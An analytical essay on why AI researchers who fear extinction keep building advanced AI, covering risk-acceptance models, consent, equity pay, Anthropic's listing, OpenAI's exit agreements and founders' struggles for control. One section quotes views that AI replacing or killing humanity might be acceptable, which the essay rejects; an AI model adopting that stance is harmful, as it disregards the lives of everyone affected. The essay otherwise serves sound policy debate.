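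Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate is for the average person and is too high for a healthy 30-year-old researcher. Suppose such a researcher has a 2% chance of dying over the next ten years, and safety research cuts the AI risk from 20% to 7% in that time. Waiting then raises their chance of reaching the long life from 80% to 91%. As Bostrom says, the old, the sick and the poor are the ones who should be in a hurry. Young, well-paid researchers have about as much to gain from waiting as anyone, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

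Someone who thinks the gamble is worth taking can still find a reason for speed in Bostrom's more detailed model. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists and researchers can test it directly. He therefore favors advancing capabilities quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. But this plan depends on someone being able and willing to stop at the right moment, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

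### Greater wealth compared with longer life

People might also accept the risk in return for being much richer. In Jones's model, a society decides whether to adopt an AI that will either kill everyone at once or raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

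The table shows the highest risk of extinction the society should accept. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which in his model raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
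| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the results for a gamma of 1 unappealing, and much economic research favors higher values. At those values, no amount of wealth justifies more than a small risk. A much longer life justifies a far larger risk, because it gives people more years alive, which is what extinction would take from them. So someone who is already rich and accepts a 20% risk for selfish reasons is probably not doing it for general prosperity. The hope of a much longer life would explain the choice better, as would private rewards from the work, such as pay or status.

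The results also depend heavily on the size of the danger. In a simpler version of the model, AI carries a yearly risk of extinction for as long as people use it to speed up growth. With a gamma of 1 and a risk of 1% a year, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. At 2% a year, society should not use it at all. Nobody knows the real risk precisely enough to choose between those answers.

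The society in Jones's model also has to either accept the current risk or reject the technology. He acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option to delay to the model, and corrected code released the following year shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Researchers who count everyone's interests

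Jones's model adds up the welfare of the whole population, so its decision-maker is not selfish. A researcher can think in the same way. Daniel Eth's *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (2023) lists several reasons researchers continue, including the belief that AGI's benefits outweigh even the risk of extinction. Such a researcher has to count the $80 billion in expected harm to others and believe that the expected benefits to others are larger.

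Much of the case for that belief rests on ordinary deaths. Bostrom puts them at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, close to 0.8% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die during it. That assumption is generous about how quickly new treatments would reach everyone, but the calculation shows how a person with no special concern for their own survival could regard delay as deadly.

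Counting future generations can reverse the conclusion. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. If extinction would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, which Bostrom once offered as a conservative estimate, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. By that reasoning, almost any delay that makes AI safer is justified. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the same reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments could not demand. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

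In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Two impartial people who agree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to proceed.

Some impartial estimates of the acceptable risk are much lower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed calling the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more. Binder concluded from this that better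 safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers could respond by building sooner.

Someone who accepted both Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's much higher estimate could not defend AI development on its benefits alone. Häggström adds that the limit has to cover the technology as a whole, because if every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

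### Accepting humanity's replacement

A few prominent figures have questioned whether the end of humanity would be a catastrophe. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. Sutton pointed out that humans had replaced earlier species and called it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. The site also describes an argument between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favors his own species.

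People who think AI could be a valuable successor to humanity can build it without acting against their beliefs. They may accept that it could end humanity and still deny that the rule against contributing to catastrophes applies, because they don't consider that outcome purely a loss. Selfishness doesn't explain their view, since they expect that they might die too.

The view requires strong assumptions about what would come after people. An AI that killed everyone might have no experiences at all, or might spend its resources on something pointless, and then nobody would be left to benefit. Even if the successors had good lives, that wouldn't entitle anyone to kill eight billion people to make room for them. Eth includes the belief that AGI is worth human extinction among his possible reasons, but his list doesn't show how many researchers hold it. Hubinger, Coxon and Amodei clearly don't,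 since they warn about extinction as something to prevent.

### Nobody else agreed to the gamble

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but the builders of superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives, including those of people who have never heard of the gamble or would refuse it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

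Häggström's earlier paper has a simpler example. A taxi reaches a bridge that is starting to open, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström observes that Altman, then preparing to release GPT-5, unlike the driver, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

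People tolerate very different risks in different settings, partly because of consent. A dying patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 20% death rate. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, and drivers have no say in that risk. A researcher who defends a 20% risk of extinction by comparing it to surgery is applying the patient's standard to a risk they impose on others.

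Consent is hard to apply to a whole planet, though. If every person had a veto, someone would block almost any large project, and Häggström concedes that technological progress would stop. Majority rule would expose some people to the danger against their will. Häggström settles for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

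Bostrom gave a partial answer in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can work out the odds without claiming the right to choose. That defends his paper, but it doesn't justify a company going ahead without asking. The company's defenders could reply that a slowdown lacks consent too, because people with fatal illnesses never agreed to wait for a cure. This reply works only if delaying a possible rescue is as serious as exposing people to a new danger, and most people don't treat the two as equal.

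The fact that researchers would die along with everyone else doesn't entitle them to impose the risk on other people. A taxi driver who wants to take a dangerous risk would be in the car too, but the passengers would still be entitled to refuse it.

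## Pay and company shares

In the calculations above, adding slightly to the risk of extinction cost a selfish researcher $10 or $100. Frontier labs pay their researchers far more than that, often millions, so money is the most obvious explanation for why people who fear AI keep building it. This explanation implies that they would quit or do different work if their pay were ordinary. Whether they would depends on when they joined, how much they already own and what they would lose by leaving.

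### How share grants work

A frontier lab usually pays a researcher a salary and a grant of company shares. The shares vest, which means the researcher gradually comes to own them by staying at the company, often over four years. Many companies also set a minimum stay, called a cliff, and someone who leaves before it gets no shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's cliff is six months and that Coxon resigned after four. OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff for new staff in December 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

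Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years, with a six-month minimum. If the share price doesn't change, this is what they keep and give up by leaving:

| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Nothing | $4 million |
| 6 months | $500,000 | $3.5 million |
| 1 year | $1 million | $3 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $2 million |
| 4 years | $4 million | Nothing |

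Leaving just before the six-month minimum is very expensive. A researcher in month four who waits two more months gains $500,000 on top of salary. After month six, each extra month adds about $83,000. Companies often make new grants before the old ones run out, so a valued employee may never reach a date when leaving costs nothing.

The grant is normally for a fixed number of shares, so its value rises and falls with the share price. If the price doubles after the first year, the $3 million still to come becomes $6 million, and the researcher would give up twice as much by quitting.

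Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs occasionally arrange for staff to sell theirs to approved investors. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Once a company lists on a stock market, anyone can buy the shares, but a lock-up agreement usually stops insiders from selling for some months. Unlike vesting, a lock-up doesn't give staff a reason to stay, because someone who resigns keeps their vested shares and can sell them when the lock-up ends.

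### Pay at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

The clearest public figures for OpenAI come from the accounts of its British subsidiary. It had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, BriefTea's summary of reporting by The Guardian, attributes £87 million of this to salaries and £168 million, about two-thirds, to shares. The average had been £1.1 million a year earlier, and the 2025 figure was 58 times what a typical full-time British worker earned.

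An average over 110 people can hide large differences. The London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, and AI researchers earn the most, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. The article adds that Meta was reportedly offering some recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Those offers went to a handful of sought-after people, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's pay at Meta.

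Meta's shares also give staff a weaker financial interest in advanced AI than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do. Meta has been listed since 2012, so its employees can sell shares soon after they vest, and most of its revenue comes from advertising. OpenAI's value depends almost entirely on AI, and much of its employees' wealth in shares depends on a stock market listing that hasn't yet happened.

Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000 a year, according to an unofficial figure from late 2025. The company's value has since multiplied, so the shares in such an offer could now be worth far more than the salary.

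### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had sold them to investors at $83 each, and the first trades were at $111.50 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). According to Nolan, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day.

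The price then fell quickly. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reports a close of $88.30 on the second day and a price below $83 after four sessions. Reports for December 4 put it above $83 again but differ on how far. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives $114.44 that morning, while *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a close of $91.88.

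These swings matter a great deal to someone with a large grant. A researcher's 48,000 shares were worth about $4 million at the offer price, $5.4 million when trading opened, and $4.2 million at the next day's close.

Anthropic's current and former employees, consultants, officers, and non-founder directors could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Even if 10,000 people split that equally, each would get $2.6 million, and early employees presumably hold much more than late ones. Insiders can sell roughly 1.3 billion more shares as lock-ups expire on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026.

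Before the listing, Anthropic had considered requiring ordinary employees to sell shares through plans that set their trades in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such plans are mainly meant to prevent insider trading, but they would also make it harder for a researcher who had just seen an alarming test result to sell before the public heard about it.

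The listing could make it financially easier for some employees to leave. An early employee who has sold several million dollars of shares no longer needs the job, and can afford to resign on principle or take a badly paid post at a nonprofit. A recent recruit with almost no vested shares still has a financial reason to stay.

### What the money can do

High pay attracts people to the labs who would otherwise work elsewhere. Few universities or safety nonprofits can match an average package of £2.3 million. But pay is probably most effective at attracting people who don't much fear AI, and their work doesn't conflict with their beliefs. Pay therefore helps explain why the labs can hire so many skilled engineers, but it is a weaker explanation for why people who fear AI work there.

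Vesting gives people a reason to stay until a particular date. It can explain why a worried researcher waits another two months or a year to resign. It explains less well why someone has stayed at a lab for six years, unless new grants keep moving the date. If vesting keeps people from leaving, resignations should cluster just after large grants vest. Researchers' stated reasons for leaving wouldn't reveal this, because someone can sincerely object to the work and still wait for their shares to vest before resigning.

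Owning shares also gives staff an interest in the company's success. Suppose that delaying a new model by three months for more safety tests would lower the share price by 5%. An employee with $4 million of shares would lose $200,000 on paper. But if their advice raises the chance of a delay by only one percentage point, giving it costs them $2,000 on average. A chief executive who can order the delay, and owns shares worth $5 billion, would lose $250 million. The conflict of interest is therefore most serious for the company's leaders, who have the largest holdings and the most influence.

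This last effect can occur even in researchers who don't stay for the money. A researcher who joined for unselfish reasons and would remain on half the pay could still be slower to recommend a costly delay than someone with no shares.

Money can discourage criticism too. Employees who warn the public may hurt the share price, annoy the managers who decide on future share grants, or risk losing shares they already own. OpenAI's exit agreements made this last risk explicit.

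### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. At the time, this equity consisted of units that entitled staff to part of OpenAI's future profits, much like shares. For some of them, it was most of what they owned.

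Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. They also let the company decide who could take part in its private share sales. At the time, those sales were almost the only way to cash in the units, so OpenAI could have left a critic with valuable units they couldn't sell.

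Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed that promise from its exit papers. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators. The same month, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained promises not to criticize it, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

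The agreements are strong evidence that OpenAI used money to limit criticism, whoever at the company knew about it. They are weaker evidence about why people stayed, because someone who signed and left quietly could keep all their equity. The threat of losing it raised the cost of public protest much more than the cost of changing jobs. It probably also distorted what outsiders could learn, since before May 2024 a former employee's silence could mean that they had no complaint or that they were protecting their equity.

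OpenAI's retreat removed only the contractual threat, and staff who own shares still have a financial reason to avoid bad publicity. But Hubinger and Marks spoke about extinction in September 2026, while they were still employees and their company was preparing to list its shares. This suggests that financial interest alone isn't enough to silence people, since it should have had the strongest effect in those weeks.

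### People who don't fit the explanation

Some researchers joined before there was much money to be made. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to give, but it paid well. The New York Times found from OpenAI's tax filings that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he told the newspaper he had turned down offers several times as large. Nolan reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start a company that had a safety team before it had a product; they could not have counted on a trillion-dollar listing five years later.

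Early joiners may also have cared about wealth. Altman was already expecting "great companies" in 2015, so some people could see that the field might make its founders rich. Joining early is still good evidence about a person's original motive, but it is much weaker evidence about their present one, because money that arrived later can explain why they stay. A researcher who joined in 2021 out of concern for safety may have lost faith in the company by 2026 and have $20 million of unvested shares.

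Pay is a weaker explanation for people who are already rich, because extra money is worth less to them. Even if every doubling of wealth is worth the same, which is the most generous assumption in Jones's tables, a $4 million grant gives someone with $100,000 more than five doublings but makes a billionaire only 0.4% richer. A billionaire founder could gain much more than $4 million by staying, but would need another billion for a single doubling. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough to cover his health insurance. He was already wealthy from investing in start-ups, so pay and shares in OpenAI are unlikely to explain why he stayed in the job then. A rich person may still want more money to give away, to fund further companies or to gain influence, but then those aims need examining.

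Money also doesn't easily explain why some safety researchers took this work for less than they could have earned elsewhere. Working on safety doesn't always mean giving up pay. Safety staff at Anthropic receive shares as their colleagues do, and those who came from a charity or a university have probably had a large raise. But a researcher who turned down a better-paid capabilities job to work on safety has shown that pay wasn't decisive, at least at the time. Nobody has published figures on how many did so.

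Turning down a higher-paying job can look more unselfish than it is. Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down job offers from Meta. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September. At the $83 offer price in November 2026, its 13.4 billion shares were worth $1.1 trillion. Even allowing for the new shares issued in between, an employee who stayed out of loyalty did about as well financially as a shrewd investor would have.

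Some of Anthropic's decisions also seem to have cost it money. Amodei listed several in October 2026 in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list. It includes delaying the Mythos model, backing California's AI safety law SB 53, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision. Calvin listed decisions that point the other way, including $500 billion of computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control.

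Amodei defends much of Calvin's list by arguing that Anthropic can influence other labs' safety practices far more if it stays at the frontier. If he is right, what serves the company's mission usually serves its shareholders too. That makes it hard to confirm or refute that money is the motive, since a sincere leader and a greedy one would both sign the computing deals.

### The dispute over holding shares

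The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI, Claude. He had concluded that joining could do some good, even though he put the chance that such companies' technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. When he announced the move, a critic asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The critic argued that someone whose job includes judging whether an AI is safe to train further or release shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding it isn't.

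Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and described two forms of it. Shares might bias his judgment, leading him to underestimate the danger. They might also give him a reason to act against his judgment, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. Refusing the shares would greatly reduce both problems, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to annoy their employer.

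He decided to accept them for now, partly because he could give much of the money away, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also listed security, freedom to change careers, help for his family and perhaps the cost of raising children, and said openly that these selfish considerations counted. To limit the pressure, he planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares collapse.

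Money influenced Carlsmith's choice without being the main reason for it. He gave other reasons for taking the job and could have done the same work for salary alone. The money affected whether he would have a financial interest in the company while doing it.

Carlsmith was less sure what the general rule should be. A lab could pay everyone in cash, which would remove this conflict for the whole staff, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay equal to their colleagues'. If safety staff gave up their shares without extra cash in return, they would earn much less than people doing capabilities research, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose the more dangerous work.

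Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of his shares to charity, disagreed with the critic and thought that friends, colleagues and the prestige of a stable job distort people's thinking far more than shares do. He said he could hardly recall thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He added that giving them up would change little even for his charitable aims, since his colleagues' much larger holdings would fund similar causes if Anthropic did well. A reader objected that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to take his word for it.

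One argument for holding shares is that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. A researcher with $4 million of Anthropic shares who calls for a pause that could halve their value is risking $2 million. The same call is less credible from a colleague without shares, who risks less by making it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was in roughly this position in 2024. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) he acknowledged a significant conflict of interest that would remain even if she sold her shares. He also wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of those shares, though he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

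The argument about credibility works only if listeners can tell whether the speaker stands to gain or lose from the warning. People who think talk of extinction is marketing will hear a shareholder's warning as more marketing. For a public audience, having no shares is simpler and more convincing. Coxon used this after resigning, when he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Colleagues inside a company, however, know what a delay would do to the share price, and they may listen more readily to someone who would lose money alongside them.

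Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors, and whose small group of trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". Anthropic doesn't apply this stricter standard to the employees who run its safety tests. They can own as many shares as the company grants them, although the directors have to rely on their test results.

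## The wish for power over advanced AI

One explanation is that some people build dangerous AI because they want to be in charge of it. People with no financial interest in an AI company can still want to influence it, and so can founders who are already billionaires. Private emails that courts and the company later made public show that OpenAI's founders suspected one another of wanting this control.

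### Why superintelligence makes control more valuable

People who believe in superintelligence expect the company that builds it first to gain much more than the winner in most industries, where a company that comes second loses some sales and tries again. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a handful of early companies might come to "control a majority of economic activity on the planet", according to Local News Matters. Russell also expected the first company to build AGI to keep extending its lead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. If the same systems could also design weapons or break into computer networks, the winner might have power over governments too.

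The wish for power over AI makes the most sense for someone who believes AI will be very capable, and the same belief makes AI frightening. But the motive also requires some confidence that the owner of a superintelligence could control it, because someone sure it would escape everyone's control has no power to gain by building it. The motive is therefore a much better explanation for a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25% than for one who puts it at 95%.

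People use the word "power-seeking" for three different things:

- A founder may want power personally, for the pleasure of being in charge or to carry out plans of their own.
- A founder may have no such wish but fear what a rival would do with the power.
- A strategy may gather power whatever its authors intend. To influence how the world develops AI, a company or charity usually has to raise a lot of money, win friends in government, place its own people in important jobs and keep some research secret.

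People in the field sometimes call such a strategy "structurally" power-seeking, which describes its effects without assuming a motive. Outsiders often distrust these strategies however good the stated reasons are. They have some grounds to, because they can see a company's power but not its intentions, which may change once it has that power.

### Racing against a rival

Suppose a founder must choose between racing to build superintelligence and leaving the field to a rival. The founder expects these results:

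| Choice | Founder controls it | Rival controls it | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Abstain | 0% | 85% | 15% |

Give the founder's own control a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. The value of a world in which the rival controls superintelligence, *v*, lies somewhere between them. Racing is then worth 0.30 + 0.50*v*, and abstaining is worth 0.85*v*. Racing is better when:

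0.30 > 0.35*v*, or *v* < 0.86

A founder should abstain if they think the rival's world would be 90% as good as their own, but race if they think it would be only 80% as good, even though racing makes catastrophe more likely.

In general, the cutoff is *c* / (*c* + *d*), where *c* is the chance of control that racing brings and *d* is the catastrophe risk it adds. The cutoff doesn't depend on the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 60% with racing and 55% without it, the cutoff would still be 0.86. A high p(doom) is therefore no reason for the founder to abstain unless racing adds a lot to the danger. If racing added 30 percentage points instead of five, the cutoff would fall to 0.50.

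Overconfidence makes racing look better than it is. Four competing founders who each think they have a 30% chance of winning can't all be right, because those chances add up to 120%. If a founder's real chance is 10%, the cutoff falls to 0.67.

Founders can give the rival's world a low value in this calculation for different reasons. Someone who wants to rule might put it at 0.3 because they would have to obey somebody else. An altruist might choose the same number because the rival is careless or is an authoritarian government, which is a version of the safer-hands argument. Both will race, so we can't infer a founder's motive from the decision to race.

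A founder who only wants a long and comfortable life has much less reason to race, because they would probably live nearly as well if a rival won.

A general fear of concentrated power doesn't justify racing either. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* argues that if one organization controlled advanced AI, everyone else would be at its mercy, and that this might be bad even if the organization behaved well. A founder who applies this argument equally to every organization should consider their own control no better than the rival's. Racing would then add five points of risk for no benefit. To justify racing, the founder must also believe that their own company would use the power better or share it more widely.

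### The founders' emails, 2015 to 2018

Altman's first emails to Musk about the project that became OpenAI show both fear of a rival and readiness to take charge. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of court exhibits. In the June email, Altman also wrote that AI should empower individuals because a "distributed" future seemed safest, but the public would have had no say in choosing the five.

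Musk feared DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis had co-founded and Google had bought. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In 2017 the founders concluded that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, needed a for-profit company to pay for enough computing power, and they had to settle who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails about this while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favors OpenAI, but the emails were written before the lawsuit. On September 4, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. OpenAI also says Musk told the others that he didn't care about the shares for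 himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

Musk set out his terms for the board in an email on September 13. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people. At 16, Musk would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed them, "we should probably lose".

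However, Musk also proposed that new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could have kept a newcomer out. Once he had appointed his four, they could have held the board at seven and preserved his control for as long as he liked.

Sutskever and Brockman objected on September 20 in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. For example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator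 if he chose.

Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but didn't answer the questions about himself. According to notes in the archive, he later said that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and needed ten days away to think.

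The emails are strong evidence that control mattered to Musk and that being chief executive mattered to Altman, because the people who wrote them had worked closely with both men and were not writing for the public. The emails are weaker evidence of why control mattered to Musk. He may have enjoyed power, or he may have trusted only himself to keep AGI away from Google. Sutskever and Brockman were guessing at his motives, and they had their own interests in the negotiation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and had neglected control because their shares seemed good enough.

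In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it should accept defeat rather than destroy the world in a close race. This ranks a rival's victory above catastrophe, but someone can accept that ranking and still race. In the example above, racing is the better choice whenever the value of the rival's world is below 0.86, and Brockman's principle implies only that the value is above zero. In the same email, he proposed building custom chips and a massive data center.

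### The Musk v. OpenAI trial

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by converting a charity into a business. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, the founders testified about the 2017 negotiations.

Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that, as Altman recalled, the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Brockman told the jury that Musk had rejected proposals to limit his authority, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). If their accounts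 are right, Musk refused an easy chance to show that his control would be temporary. But both men were defendants and had reason to make him look like the one who wanted power.

Musk replied that his majority would have shrunk as new investors joined. He compared it to his stake in Tesla, which began as a majority and is now about 15%, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026). The comparison supports his point about ownership, but a founder can keep firm control of a company with far less than half its shares. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also accused his co-founders of going back on an agreement because they wanted to own as much of the company as possible.

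Brockman's private journal gave that accusation some support. In August 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By the time of the trial his stake was worth close to $30 billion. But he and Sutskever had proposed a structure that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%. A person who wanted power above all would be unlikely to offer someone else a majority, so money seems to explain Brockman's position better than a wish for power does. He defended the outcome by pointing out that OpenAI's nonprofit also owned a stake, worth as much as $200 billion, that it could use for good causes.

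OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The jurors therefore did not have to decide which founder had wanted control, although each camp had accused the other of it. They took less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Musk has distrusted one rival after another, which may mean that he simply wants to be in charge. He helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Larry Page, he worried about Hassabis, and he later concluded that Altman couldn't be trusted either. In 2025 he offered $97 billion to take control of OpenAI. One reader of the published emails suspects that if Musk hadn't objected to Page's views, he would have found some other reason to build AGI himself, because people like him and Altman want to do the most important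 thing and think they can do it best. Another finds the fear of Hassabis odd, since Hassabis appears to hold ordinary humanist values. But Musk could have been right about some of his rivals, and Sutskever and Brockman, who also worried about Musk, came to share his worry about Hassabis.

### The OpenAI board dispute of November 2023

OpenAI didn't adopt Musk's plan, and its nonprofit board kept legal authority over the for-profit company it created in 2019. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him, which it did on November 17.

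Former directors testified at the trial that they had acted because of a pattern in his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists some of their specific complaints:

- Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved one.
- Microsoft had run a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee hadn't approved, and he didn't inform the directors.
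- Directors were surprised to discover that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up investment fund. He said he didn't benefit from it.

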